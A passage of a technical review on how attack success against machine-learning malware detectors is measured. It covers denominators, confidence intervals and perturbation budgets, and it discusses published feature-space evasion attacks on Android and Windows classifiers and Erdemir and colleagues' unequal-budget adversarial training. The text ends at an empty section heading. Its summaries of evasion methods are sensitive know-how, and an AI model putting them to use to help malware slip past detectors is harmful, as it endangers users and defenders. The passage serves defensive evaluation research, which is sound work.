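Converting an ASR (*A*) into either of the other two measures requires the original detection rate (*R*₀). An ASR of 60% leaves a detection rate of 36% if the detector started at 90%, and 20% if it started at 50%. The evasion rate exceeds the ASR by (1 − *R*₀)(1 − *A*), which is 4 points in the first case and 20 in the second. The gap is large only when the detector misses a lot of malware before the attack and the attack often fails on the rest.

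### What the denominator includes

These conversions fail when an attack makes previously missed malware detectable. If *g* is the share of all malware that changes from missed to detected, then *R*₁ = *R*₀(1 − *A*) + *g*, and the relative drop is *A* − *g*/*R*₀, which understates the ASR whenever *g* is above zero. Gressel and colleagues, who studied phishing websites, deliberately kept the sites that their models had already missed, in case the perturbations improved detection. Their attack reduced a random forest's recall from 97.5% to 3.7%, a relative drop of 96.2%.

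The value of *g* is probably small in most experiments, but *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports an exception. Košťál and Jureček modified real Windows malware and scored the files with a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 data. The classifier detected 18,750 of the 44,607 original samples, and 18,441 of those evaded it after modification, an ASR of 98.4%. At the original detection rate of 42%, the simple formula predicts an evasion rate of 99.3% over all malware. The actual rate was 92.5% (41,037 of the 44,347 files in the final set), because the classifier detected 3,001 samples after modification that it had originally missed.

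Detections fell from 18,750 to 3,310, a relative drop of only about 82%. When the evasion rate is below the ASR and both figures cover the same samples, some malware that the classifier had missed must have become detected. An attacker could have left those 3,001 files unmodified and reached the predicted evasion rate of 99.3%, so 92.5% is below what an attacker could have achieved. It also overstates the attack's effect, because the classifier had missed 57.9% of the samples before anyone modified them.

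Including benign files in the denominator causes a different problem. Some studies, such as that of Alevcan and colleagues, also count misclassified benign files as successes. In the example, the overall error rate is 6% before the attack, so treating it as an ASR would mean counting successes when no attack had taken place. Even if every malware sample evaded detection, the rate would rise only to 51%.

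If *w* is the share of malware in the test set, the overall error rate is *w* times the evasion rate plus (1 − *w*) times the false-positive rate, so it depends on the mix of files. Suppose 64% of the malware evades a detector with a 2% false-positive rate. The error rate is 33% on a test set of 1,000 malware and 1,000 benign files, but 8.2% if there are 9,000 benign files. A paper using the larger test set could report 91.8% accuracy under attack, even though the detector misses 64% of the malware.

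A test set can also mix perturbed malware with the originals. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) reports results on the original test data plus a perturbed counterpart of each malicious sample. On such a set, the detector in the example would have a recall of 63%, (900 + 360)/2,000, although it detects only 36% of the perturbed malware.

Some defences refuse to classify suspicious inputs, so the success rate depends on how these refusals are counted. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested PAD-SMA, an Android defence with a second model that flags vectors that appear manipulated. When the attack did not account for this second model, the model flagged 96.68% of the attacked samples. Counting these as detected gave a success rate of 3.32%, while excluding them gave 100%. Both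 figures are correct, but the 100% figure covers only the few samples that the second model let through. The 3.32% figure is more relevant to a user who blocks every flagged app.

### Different thresholds and the common malware set

A detector's threshold determines which malware it detects before the attack, and therefore the denominator of its ASR. Suppose a second detector catches only 500 of the 1,000 samples in the example, and the attack makes 200 of those pass as benign. Its ASR is 40%, against 60% for the first detector, but it catches less malware both before the attack (500 samples against 900) and after it (300 against 360).

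Setting all thresholds to the same false-positive rate only partly solves the problem. A 2025 competition described by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues required every entry to keep its false-positive rate below 1%, so that no team could gain robustness by flagging everything. But two models with the same false-positive rate can still detect different malware. A threshold also needs to be checked on the model in use. Košťál and Jureček took their threshold of 0.871 from tests on EMBER's 2017 data and warn that it may not keep the false-positive rate below 0.1% for the 2018 model.

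In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) avoided differing denominators when comparing nine versions of a Windows malware detector. They set each version's threshold on held-out benign files, using false-positive limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. For each test month and limit, they then attacked only the samples that all nine versions detected, which they call the common malware set, so every version's ASR has the same denominator. They report the detection rate on all unmodified malware separately, because a version that detects little malware can still have a low ASR.

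This fair comparison excludes a lot of data. The common set ranged from 54 samples (September 2024, 0.5% limit) to 541 (November 2024, 2% limit), whereas the full dataset contains 1,337 malware samples from September 2024. A single weak detector shrinks the set for all the others, and one of the nine versions detected only 31% of unmodified malware on average, compared with 70% for the version without any defence.

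Li and colleagues point out that the common set contains only the most confidently detected malware. These samples tend to lie further above the detection threshold, so an attack will probably succeed on them less often than on all the malware a given model detects. Adding a tenth model could change the set and therefore the ASR of the other nine. The common set is good for ranking models within one study, but its success rates don't carry over to a study with different models.

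### How much a small sample can show

Zero successes in 54 attempts does not mean a success rate of zero. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is useless here because it gives a range of zero width when *p* is 0. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

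(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With no successes, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 54 samples the upper limit is 3.84/57.84, or about 6.6%. For 541 samples it is 0.7%.

The confidence interval is widest when the ASR is near 50%. If an attack succeeded on 27 of 54 samples, the interval would run from 37% to 63%. A single month with 54 samples therefore can't distinguish a defence with an ASR of 45% from one with 55%, unless the comparison accounts for both having faced the same samples. With 541 samples, a 50% ASR would have an interval of 46% to 54%. In the worked example, 540 successes in 900 attempts give an interval of about 57% to 63%.

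Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the formula assumes that the samples are independent. Malware samples from the same family resemble one another, so an attack that works on one will often work on the rest. Li and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, and the 1,337 samples from September 2024 belong to 92 families.

### Success within a budget and success at any budget

An ASR is incomplete without the budget. For yes/no features, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi write ASR*ₖ* for the share of attacks that evade the detector with at most *k* feature changes, and ASR∞ for the share that succeed with any number of changes. Their strongest attack on PAD-SMA, this time designed to fool the second model too, succeeded 36.34% of the time within 10 changes, 89.79% within 50 and 94.56% without a limit. They attacked all 3,104 malware samples in their test set, including any that PAD-SMA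 already missed, but it missed only 0.81% of unmodified malware, so this hardly affects the figures.

Some papers instead give the median size of the successful perturbations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that an ASR at a fixed budget and a median perturbation size are incompatible criteria, which makes attacks hard to compare. The median can also mislead because it leaves out the failures. In the test where the attack ignored PAD-SMA's second model, only 3.32% of the attacks got past both models, but the median of two changed features makes the defence look weak. If each failure were counted as an infinitely large perturbation, the median would be the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

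A curve of success rate against budget shows both how often an attack succeeds at each budget and how large a perturbation it needs. Researchers can produce the curve by running a bounded attack at many budgets, or by searching for each sample's smallest evading perturbation and counting how many fit within each budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every sample. If it never does, even with an enormous budget, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons. With malware, however, the cause may instead be locked features that leave some samples with no evading vector.

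Readers can tell which denominator a curve uses from its value at a budget of zero. An ASR over detected malware must be 0% there. In the worked example, the evasion rate over all malware starts at 10%, and the overall error rate starts at 6%.

Curves for two models can also cross, so which model is more robust may depend on the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that this was common among image classifiers. When they varied the budget on a standard benchmark with L2 limits, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. There is no obvious reason to expect more stable rankings for malware classifiers, where the choice of budget is even more arbitrary.

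### Why a measured success rate is a lower bound

A successful attack proves that an evading vector exists within the budget, whereas a failed one may only reflect a weak search.

Scionis and colleagues put the argument in terms of distances. Let *d*\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label of a sample *x*, and *d*(*x*) the size of the smallest one that an attack finds. If the attack succeeds on *x* within a budget of *ε*, then *d*\*(*x*) ≤ *d*(*x*) ≤ *ε*, so the best possible attack would also succeed on *x*, and it may succeed on other samples too. For example, suppose four detected samples have true minimum distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the attack finds perturbations of 0.1, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6. At a budget of 0.3, the measured ASR is 25%, but the best attack would achieve 50%.

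The measured attack success rate (ASR) is a lower bound on the ASR of the best attack against the same model, with the same samples, threshold and budget, so the measured detection rate under attack is an upper bound on the detection rate against that best attack.

An attack's success rate can be a very loose lower bound on how often a defence can be evaded. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran seven attacks on PAD-SMA with no limit on the number of changes. The success rates ranged from 37% to 95%. All seven are valid lower bounds, but only the highest is much use to someone deciding whether to trust the defence.

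Combining attacks sample by sample can tighten the bound further, and Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks this way, not only by their averages. Suppose a second attack in the worked example evades with 450 of the 900 detected samples, including 150 on which the first attack failed. Its own ASR is 50%, but together the two attacks succeed on 690 samples, or 77%. Scionis and colleagues use the term "attack frontier" for the result of taking the best perturbation from a pool of attacks. The frontier still depends on which attacks are in the pool, and adding a new one can raise the success rate.

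Only exact methods, such as sorting the weights of a linear model with yes/no features, find the highest attack success rate (ASR) possible within a budget. For some neural networks, researchers can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a particular sample, which puts an upper bound on the ASR. Carlini and colleagues caution that such proofs cover only the samples examined.

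When an attack has no successes in 54 attempts, the confidence interval's upper limit of 6.6% applies only to the same attack on more malware of the same kind. The interval does not account for a weak search, and a better attack could succeed far more often on the same 54 samples.

### Vectors that no file could produce

A feature-space ASR counts an evading vector as a success whether or not any working program could have those features. If only 135 of the 540 evading vectors in the example satisfied the known rules of the file format, the success rate among the 900 detected samples would drop from 60% to 15%. The lower figure may be too low, because the attack didn't restrict its search to valid vectors. The loan-application experiment of Zeng and colleagues showed how many more an attack can find when it enforces the rules from the start. Passing the known rules also doesn't guarantee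 a working file, which is why the competition that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues entered tests modified apps on a separate track.

Herzog and colleagues describe feature-space attacks as a theoretical upper bound. This is true only of the best possible attack, and only if the budget covers every change a real attacker could make. Then, removing the impossible vectors can only reduce the attacker's options. But a measured ASR comes from an imperfect search, so it may be lower than the success rate of a real attacker who searches better or exceeds the budget. It may also be much higher than that rate if most of the evading vectors are impossible.

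## Early tests on yes/no features

Gradient attacks can produce impossible values when the features are yes/no answers. If FGSM raises the entry for a permission in a DREBIN vector from 0 to 0.3, no app can match the result, because an app either requests a permission or doesn't. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers adapted gradient attacks to such features and tested the first defences.

The usual max-norm budget does not suit yes/no features, because a limit below 1 permits no valid change and a limit of 1 lets every feature flip at once. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, therefore limited the number of changed features. This number equals both the L0 and the L1 distance, because each flip changes one entry by exactly 1.

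### Rounding, or changing whole features

Grosse and colleagues avoided fractional feature values by using the gradient only to rank features. Their attack adds the absent feature with the steepest slope towards "benign", recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes or the budget runs out. The ranking can be wrong on a neural network, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and the attack changes a feature from 0 to 1. This problem doesn't arise on a linear model, where the effect is proportional to the size of the change.

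Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, allowed fractional feature values during iterative FGSM and rounded them to 0 or 1 at the end. One version uses the same cut-off for every feature. The other draws a random cut-off for each, so a value of 0.3 has a 30% chance of becoming 1.

Rounding feature values to 0 or 1 can undo a successful perturbation. Suppose an app has a malware score of 1 and evades detection if its score falls below 0. The attacker can add any of four absent features, each of which lowers the score by 0.6. Setting all four to 0.45 lowers the score to −0.08, but rounding with a cut-off of one half returns them to 0 and the score to 1. Fully adding just two of the features would have lowered the score to −0.2. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi were still working on this step in 2025, with a rounding method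 meant to preserve the attack's success while changing few features.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also proposed two methods that change whole features. Bit Gradient Ascent (BGA) can add many features per step, choosing those whose slopes are large compared with the rest. Bit Coordinate Ascent (BCA) considers only the feature with the largest slope. All four methods keep the original vector if they find no vector with a higher loss, so they never turn missed malware into detected malware.

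### Features may be added but not removed

Most of these experiments let an attacker add features but not remove them, on the assumption that extra material leaves a program working. Al-Dujaili and colleagues write the permitted set as

*S*(*x*) = {*x*′ in {0, 1}ᵐ : *x*′ᵢ = 1 wherever *x*ᵢ = 1}

where *m* is the number of features. If *k* of them are already present, the set contains 2^(*m*−*k*) vectors. With three features, malware at (1, 0, 0) can reach four vectors including its own, and malware at (0, 1, 1) can reach only two. Their dataset of Windows programs has 22,761 features, one for each system function, so nobody could try every combination.

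Grosse and colleagues were stricter, allowing at most 20 added features, all from the app's manifest. The average malicious app in DREBIN had 62 features.

The rule also helps defenders, who can build classifiers whose malware score never falls when features are added. But it is an assumption about files that feature-space experiments don't check. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls the rule a simplification and allows removals too, because real attackers can remove features.

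### The first results

Grosse and colleagues achieved attack success rates of 63% to 69% in most configurations against networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, adding 13 to 15 features on average. *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection*, the 2017 conference version of the work, reports a rate of 63%.

The ASR ranged from 35% to 84% across the networks, with no clear pattern. For one small network, it rose from 56% to 84% when the share of malware in each training batch increased from 40% to 50%. Differences of a few points between a defended and an undefended network therefore mean little here. Retraining one network on 100 adversarial samples lowered the ASR from 73% to 67%, but using 250 samples raised it to 79%. Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of the labels, lowered the ASR to 38.5% in the best case, but the distilled network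 missed more unmodified malware.

Linear detectors did worse. In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning Based Android Malware Classifiers* (2019), Abaid, Kaafar and Jha attacked 1,010 malicious apps that their copy of DREBIN's linear classifier detected. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier reduced the detection rate from 100% to 0% with fewer than 25 whole-feature changes per app. An attacker who did not know the training data, features or algorithm still reduced it to 12%. The changes included feature removals, some of which would break a real app, and Abaid and colleagues call the results a theoretical limit. They found neural networks and random forests more resilient, but a random forest trained on the original data had detected only 4% of the malware before the attack.

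On Windows programs, Al-Dujaili and colleagues' undefended network missed 8.1% of the malware before any attack. The two rounding methods and BGA each raised this to 99.7%, while BCA raised it to 41.7%, an ASR of about 37%. BCA could add at most 50 features, while the rounding methods had no limit. This difference in budget can't fully explain BCA's lower rate, because Grosse and colleagues' attack also adds features one at a time and reached 99.7% on the same network. A flaw in BCA's search may be responsible. Its published formula allows BCA to select a feature that the malware already has. The addition-only rule then cancels the change, and the next step starts from the same vector.

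The same study tested adversarial training, with one network for each attack method. Each network resisted the attack it had trained on, but nearly all did badly against at least one other. The network trained on BCA, for example, missed 7.9% of the malware under BCA and 99.5% under either rounding attack. The network trained with random rounding did much better, missing between 5.9% and 7.0% under the four attacks and 35.0% under the attack of Grosse and colleagues, which it had not trained on. Some of the gain came from flagging more files of every kind, as its false-positive rate rose from 8.2% to 11.8%.

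### The 2019 comparison

Until then, each attack had been tested on its own dataset and network. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, ran twelve attacks under common conditions on two Android datasets, DREBIN and APDS. They reduced DREBIN to the 500 features that best separated the classes. APDS contains 398 apps described by 330 permissions. Half of the APDS apps are malicious, compared with about 4% in DREBIN. The networks for both datasets had four hidden layers.

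The table gives the percentage of all test malware that the undefended networks missed, including malware they missed before the attack.

| Attack | DREBIN, 500 features | APDS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| Iterative FGSM, either kind of rounding | 15.0 | 100.0 |
| BGA | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| BCA | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| Adding features one at a time (Grosse and colleagues) | 32.8 | 100.0 |
| Adding random features | 6.0 | 11.7 |
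| Removing features that indicate malware | 25.4 | 100.0 |
| Alternately removing and adding | 27.0 | 100.0 |
| MalGAN | 0.0 | 77.1 |

The iterative FGSM variants, which Podschwadt and Takabi describe as the most effective, were so only among the four methods that Al-Dujaili and colleagues proposed. On APDS, several other attacks also reached 100% evasion. On DREBIN, iterative FGSM evaded detection less than half as often as adding one feature at a time, and it changed more features (7.2 on average, against 1.9).

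BCA looks weak on both datasets. Podschwadt and Takabi's text gives its evasion rates as 12% on DREBIN and 14% on APDS, but the networks already missed 5% and 12% of the malware without any attack. On DREBIN, the more precise figures in the table imply an ASR of 7.5%. On APDS, the percentages fit a test set of 51 malicious apps, so the rise from 11.7% to 13.7% is a single app. BGA had no effect on either dataset, although it had evaded detection almost perfectly on the Windows features.

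These baselines are uncertain because the same paper elsewhere reports miss rates without an attack of 10% for DREBIN and 4% for APDS. If 10% is right, BCA's effect on DREBIN falls to under three percentage points. The 100% results are much more reliable, since 51 successes in 51 attempts give a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of 93%.

MalGAN trains a neural network to generate feature vectors meant to evade detection. On DREBIN, it changed an average of 227 of the 500 features, and the detector then caught every malicious app, including those it had missed before the changes.

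Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that DREBIN was harder to attack because selecting 500 features left the attacks with fewer options. Grosse and colleagues had found the opposite. Their attack usually succeeded at least 70% of the time when they kept between 250 and 1,600 of the most informative features, and up to 99% when they trained only on manifest features. With fewer features, each one has more influence on the score. The two studies used different networks and permitted different additions, so they don't settle whether feature selection makes a classifier harder to attack.

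The attacks on DREBIN may also have stopped too early. The one-at-a-time attack could make 25 changes but averaged fewer than two. If that average includes failed attempts, most of those ended well short of the limit, and the 32.8% figure reflects the search method more than the network's robustness.

Because benign apps dominate the test set, the DREBIN network's accuracy fell only from 99% to 98% under an attack that made it miss a third of the malware.

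### Four defences

Podschwadt and Takabi report defence results mainly for APDS. They tested distillation, adversarial training, an ensemble of three networks of different shapes, and random feature nullification, which switches off a random set of features during training and classification. The figures are again percentages of malware missed.

| Attack | No defence | Distillation | Random nullification | Adversarial training | Ensemble |
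|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 12.0 | 85.6 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Iterative FGSM, fixed rounding | 100.0 | 100.0 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 100.0 |
| BGA | 11.7 | 100.0 | 72.5 | 3.9 | 100.0 |
| BCA | 13.7 | 31.4 | 68.5 | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| Adding one at a time | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 27.5 | 100.0 |
| Removing features | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MalGAN | 77.1 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 62.5 | 12.5 |

Distillation and the ensemble did not stop the strong attacks, and both made BGA succeed every time. This suggests that BGA failed on the undefended network because its search was inadequate. On DREBIN, distillation produced a network that was useless even without an attack. Random nullification seems to resist iterative FGSM, but the network using it missed 85.6% of unmodified malware.

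Only adversarial training helped substantially. Podschwadt and Takabi trained a network with iterative FGSM and fixed rounding, and it missed 7.8% under that attack. Under the one-at-a-time attack it missed 27.5%, with a confidence interval of about 17% to 41%. Adversarial training gave no protection when the attacker could only remove features. They included this case for completeness but consider removing features much harder to do in a real app. They give no false-positive rate for the adversarially trained network, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from flagging more apps.

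The 2020 framework that allowed feature removals combined adversarial training with an ensemble and a network that learns to undo perturbations. On DREBIN, it averaged 89.14% accuracy over nine white-box attacks. Adversarial training alone failed against three of the nine, including BCA, which had nearly failed as an attack the year before. The 89.14% average doesn't show how the framework performed against the strongest attack, and researchers later retested adversarially trained Android models with stronger attacks.

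### What a change of 0.10 means

Some recent Android research still uses fractional budgets. In *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, Irawan and Atmajaya (2026) tested two linear detectors and an ensemble of both on about 100,000 apps. PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.10 reduced their F1 scores by 68% to 84%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious.

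An F1 loss can't be read directly as an ASR, because the conversion depends partly on the number of false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious apps and wrongly flags 100 benign ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.9. If the attack changes only malware, relative F1 losses of 68% and 84% correspond to detection rates of about 19% and 9%. The ASRs, measured on the 900 apps originally detected, are roughly 79% and 91%.

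Whether the 0.10 describes apps that could exist depends on which features were used. The data come from the *AndroMD Android Malware Dataset* (Prasad and Chandra, 2025), which has three subsets: counts of suspicious code tokens, yes/no indicators of malicious behaviour, and permissions. In their abstract, Irawan and Atmajaya describe the features only as static, which fits all three subsets.

A budget of 0.10 can allow a real change to a count. If a token appears up to 200 times and the researcher rescales the counts to run from 0 to 1, the budget allows 20 more or 20 fewer occurrences. For yes/no features coded as 0 and 1, such as whether an app requests a permission, it allows only a tenth of the change from one value to the other, and rounding at one half would restore the original app. Standardising the features makes the allowed change even smaller. A feature that 1% of apps have has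 a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a budget of 0.10 standard deviations allows only a hundredth of the change from 0 to 1.

But these fractional changes add up in a linear model. If 1,000 features have weights of the same size, changing each by 0.10 can shift the score as much as flipping 100 of them. If the features are yes/no, the reported losses therefore measure how sensitive the detectors are to a change spread over all their inputs, not how many features an attacker would have to add.

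Irawan and Atmajaya also report that PGD consistently outperformed FGSM. This is odd for linear detectors, because FGSM already finds the best perturbation within a max-norm budget. The difference probably comes from how they set up the attacks or the loss, such as a loss whose gradient vanishes for confidently detected malware. Abaid and colleagues provide firmer evidence that linear Android detectors are fragile, because their attack only switched features fully on or off, though it relied partly on removing features, which might break the app.

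## Unequal budgets for Windows features

Fractional changes are less of a problem on Windows, because many EMBER features are sizes, proportions or entropies that can take intermediate values. Deciding how far each feature may move is harder. Erdemir and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) replaced the equal budget in adversarial training with budgets that differ by feature. They tested the trained networks on altered files, so the budgets limit only the perturbed training examples, not the test attacks.

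### Why equal budgets suit pixels better

Unlike pixels, file features don't share one scale, and rescaling them solves only part of the problem. Erdemir and colleagues standardised their features, but note that the ranges can still differ. For example, switching on a yes/no feature that 1% of files have is a change of about ten standard deviations, which no L2 budget below 10 allows in full. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) similarly points out that switching between categories always uses a large, fixed L2 distance, while a much smaller change to a numerical feature may fool the model just as well.

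Features also depend on one another. In a loan dataset that Erdemir and colleagues also used, credit amount and payment period have a correlation of 0.62, which an equal budget does not account for. Some malware features are fixed because the malware needs them.

Erdemir and colleagues use a two-feature example to illustrate the problem with giving every feature the same budget. Training with an L2 budget of 0.5 gives enough protection along the first feature but too little along the second. A budget of 0.8 protects the second feature, but the permitted regions of the two classes then overlap along the first, so the model misclassifies some unmodified points. Allowing 0.5 along the first feature and 0.8 along the second avoids both problems.

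*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) raises the same objection, arguing that neither the perturbation methods developed for images nor their similarity measures carry over to tabular data.

### How to set the weights

The general constraint is

‖Ω*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

where Ω is a matrix that rescales or mixes the feature changes before the formula measures their length. Erdemir and colleagues measured L2 length in their experiments. If Ω is the identity matrix, which leaves every change as it is, the constraint becomes an ordinary equal budget.

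A diagonal Ω gives each feature its own weight. With weights of 1 and 4 and an *ε* of 1, the first feature can change by at most 1 and the second by at most 0.25. The two features share the budget, so if the first changes by 0.6, the second can change by at most 0.2, because 0.6² + (4 × 0.2)² = 1.

The simplest choice is a mask, which separates the features that an attacker can change from those that stay fixed. Erdemir and colleagues write it as a diagonal matrix with ones for the changeable features and zeros for the rest. Read literally, ‖Ω*δ*‖ would put no limit on changes to a fixed feature, because its weight is zero. The mask therefore has to act on the perturbation itself, and in their experiments Erdemir and colleagues perturbed only the changeable features.

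Weights can also come from the data. Erdemir and colleagues made each feature's weight proportional to 1/|*ρ*|, where *ρ* is the feature's linear (Pearson) correlation with the malware label. A feature with a correlation of 0.5 can therefore change five times as far as one with a correlation of 0.1. They did the same with Shapley values, which measure a feature's average contribution to the model's output across different combinations of the other features.

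Both rules give the largest budgets to the most important features, but it isn't obvious that they should. LowProFool, an attack described in *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness* (Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues, 2025), instead penalises changes more heavily the more important the feature is.

The last choice, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for correlations between features. It is the square root of *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.05. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives about 3.16, although both changes have the same straight-line length. A Mahalanobis budget therefore allows a change that follows this correlation to be three times as large as one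 that goes against it.

Erdemir and colleagues computed Σ in two ways, from all the training data and from the benign files alone, the second to steer perturbations towards the benign class. Σ has no inverse when features are exactly dependent, as with byte proportions that add up to one, so anyone applying this budget to EMBER has to adjust the matrix first.

### The test on altered Windows files

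For the Windows experiment, Erdemir and colleagues trained a four-layer network on EMBER's 600,000 labelled feature vectors. They perturbed 90% of the malware vectors with an L2 version of PGD and left the benign vectors unchanged.

The test malware consisted of 9,000 real programs with added content that left their core function intact. An attack guided by a model's score produced three sets of 1,000 files each, with each set aimed at a different model: an ordinary network, a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget, and EMBER's tree baseline. Another three sets, of 2,000 files each, had fixed additions that didn't depend on any model.

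The same *ε* allows perturbations of different sizes depending on Ω, so Erdemir and colleagues chose a separate *ε* for each method so that the training perturbations had about the same average L2 length. The table gives the defence success rate, which is the percentage of altered files that the network still detected, averaged over five training runs. The ordinary network's rate was 73%.

| Average distortion | Equal | Pearson | Shapley | Mahalanobis, all files | Mahalanobis, benign files | Mask |
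|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| 6.7 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| 11 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| 18 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 94.8 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 95.8 |

Every unequal budget beat the equal one at the same average distortion. But a defender can choose the distortion as well as the weights, so it is fairer to compare each method's best results. The equal budget peaked at 90.2% and the best data-driven budget at 90.9%. The 0.7-point difference is no larger than the spread Erdemir and colleagues report for the equal budget (±0.71). Most of the improvement over the ordinary network came from adversarial training itself, regardless of the weights.

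The mask did much better, at 95.8%, but it was built with knowledge of the test attacks. Erdemir and colleagues observed that those attacks affected only the byte histogram, the byte-entropy histogram and the section information, and they built the mask from those three groups, which they call best-case expert knowledge. The groups contain 767 of the 2,381 features, so the mask concentrated the same distortion on about a third of the features.

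Accuracy on unmodified files was 96.6% for the ordinary network and between 94.9% and 96.3% for the others. Erdemir and colleagues don't compare the networks at a fixed false-positive rate, so some of the differences in defence success could arise because some networks flag more files of every kind.

The averages also don't show how widely evasion rates varied between the test sets. Of the files aimed at the ordinary network, 83% evaded it. At an average distortion of 18, the rate for these files fell to 15% with the equal budget, 13% with the benign Mahalanobis budget and 4% with the mask. In one of the sets with fixed additions, only 3.5% of files evaded the ordinary network, but about 5% evaded each of the three defended ones.

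None of the files were designed to evade a network trained with an unequal budget, so the results measure how well attacks on other models transferred. A direct attack could lower every figure in the table. One set of files was designed to evade a network trained with an equal budget, which may have put the other equal-budget networks at a disadvantage.

### The PDF result

Erdemir and colleagues found a clearer benefit on PDF files. Their dataset has 110,841 samples with 135 features each, and the test attack could add, remove and swap objects inside a file. The ordinary network detected 11.1% of the altered malware. Training with an equal budget raised this to 87.4%, and training with the benign Mahalanobis budget raised it to 92.9%. These are the best results for each defence, both reached at an average distortion of 1.

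Both defences lowered accuracy on unmodified files, from 99.52% to 97.64% with the equal budget and 97.83% with the unequal one, which means more than four times as many errors. The PDF result comes from a single attack, and Erdemir and colleagues do not report how much it varied between training runs.

### What the matching leaves uncontrolled

An equal L2 budget caps every perturbation at the same length, whereas an unequal budget with the same average perturbation length can produce some much longer ones. A network trained with the unequal budget may benefit from the extra length of those perturbations rather than from their direction.

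Erdemir and colleagues ran an experiment on spam accounts that helps to separate the two effects. Against an equal-budget PGD attack, a network trained with an equal budget detected 30.5% of the perturbed accounts, and one trained with a Mahalanobis budget detected 61.8%. A third network had to satisfy both constraints in training, which capped the length of each perturbation, and it detected 47.9%. The cap therefore removed a little under half of the gain. (These figures are for an average training distortion of 0.3 and an attack budget of 0.5. At larger training distortions, the three networks were much closer together.)

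The training attack also limits the effect of Ω. According to their formula, Erdemir and colleagues take an ordinary gradient step and, if the result exceeds the budget, shrink every feature change by the same factor. On a linear model, an attack that starts at the original vector would therefore always move in the same direction, and Ω would affect only how far it goes. The best attack within the budget would instead shift towards features with low weights in Ω. A neural network's gradient changes along the way, so Ω can influence the direction, but only indirectly. This may help to explain why the data-driven budgets gained so little on EMBER, while the mask, which removes features outright, gained much more.

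### Correlation and what an attacker can change

Correlations between features describe the programs in a dataset, and an attacker may be able to break them without effort. If larger programs tend to import more functions, a Mahalanobis budget discourages raising the file size alone, even though an attacker can add data to a file without adding any imports. The covariance matrix also cannot express some real restrictions, such as a rule that one count never exceeds another. Simonetto and colleagues found that ignoring such rules overstates robustness and leads to worse choices of model and defence.

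Erdemir and colleagues offer a theorem in support of the Mahalanobis budget. They call an adversarial example *γ*-consistent if its probability density is at least *γ* under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. In their proof, the logarithm of that density is

log *γ* = *C* − ½*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*

where *C* is a constant. Keeping the Mahalanobis distance within *ε* therefore keeps log *γ* at or above *C* − *ε*²/2, and a tighter budget guarantees a higher density.

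The theorem holds only for Gaussian data, as Erdemir and colleagues acknowledge. EMBER's features are far from Gaussian, since they include yes/no flags and more than a thousand hashed import columns. The proof also evaluates the density at the perturbation *δ*, where one would expect the changed vector *x* + *δ*, so it shows that the change is likely, not that the changed vector resembles a real file. A malware vector that lies far from all benign files will still be far from them after a small change.

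He and colleagues avoid this second problem by measuring the Mahalanobis distance from the finished vector to the centre of the data. They call the vector an outlier if this distance exceeds the square root of a critical value from the chi-squared distribution. With two features and a 5% significance level, the threshold is about 2.45. It still depends on the data being roughly Gaussian.

### Certificates with unequal budgets

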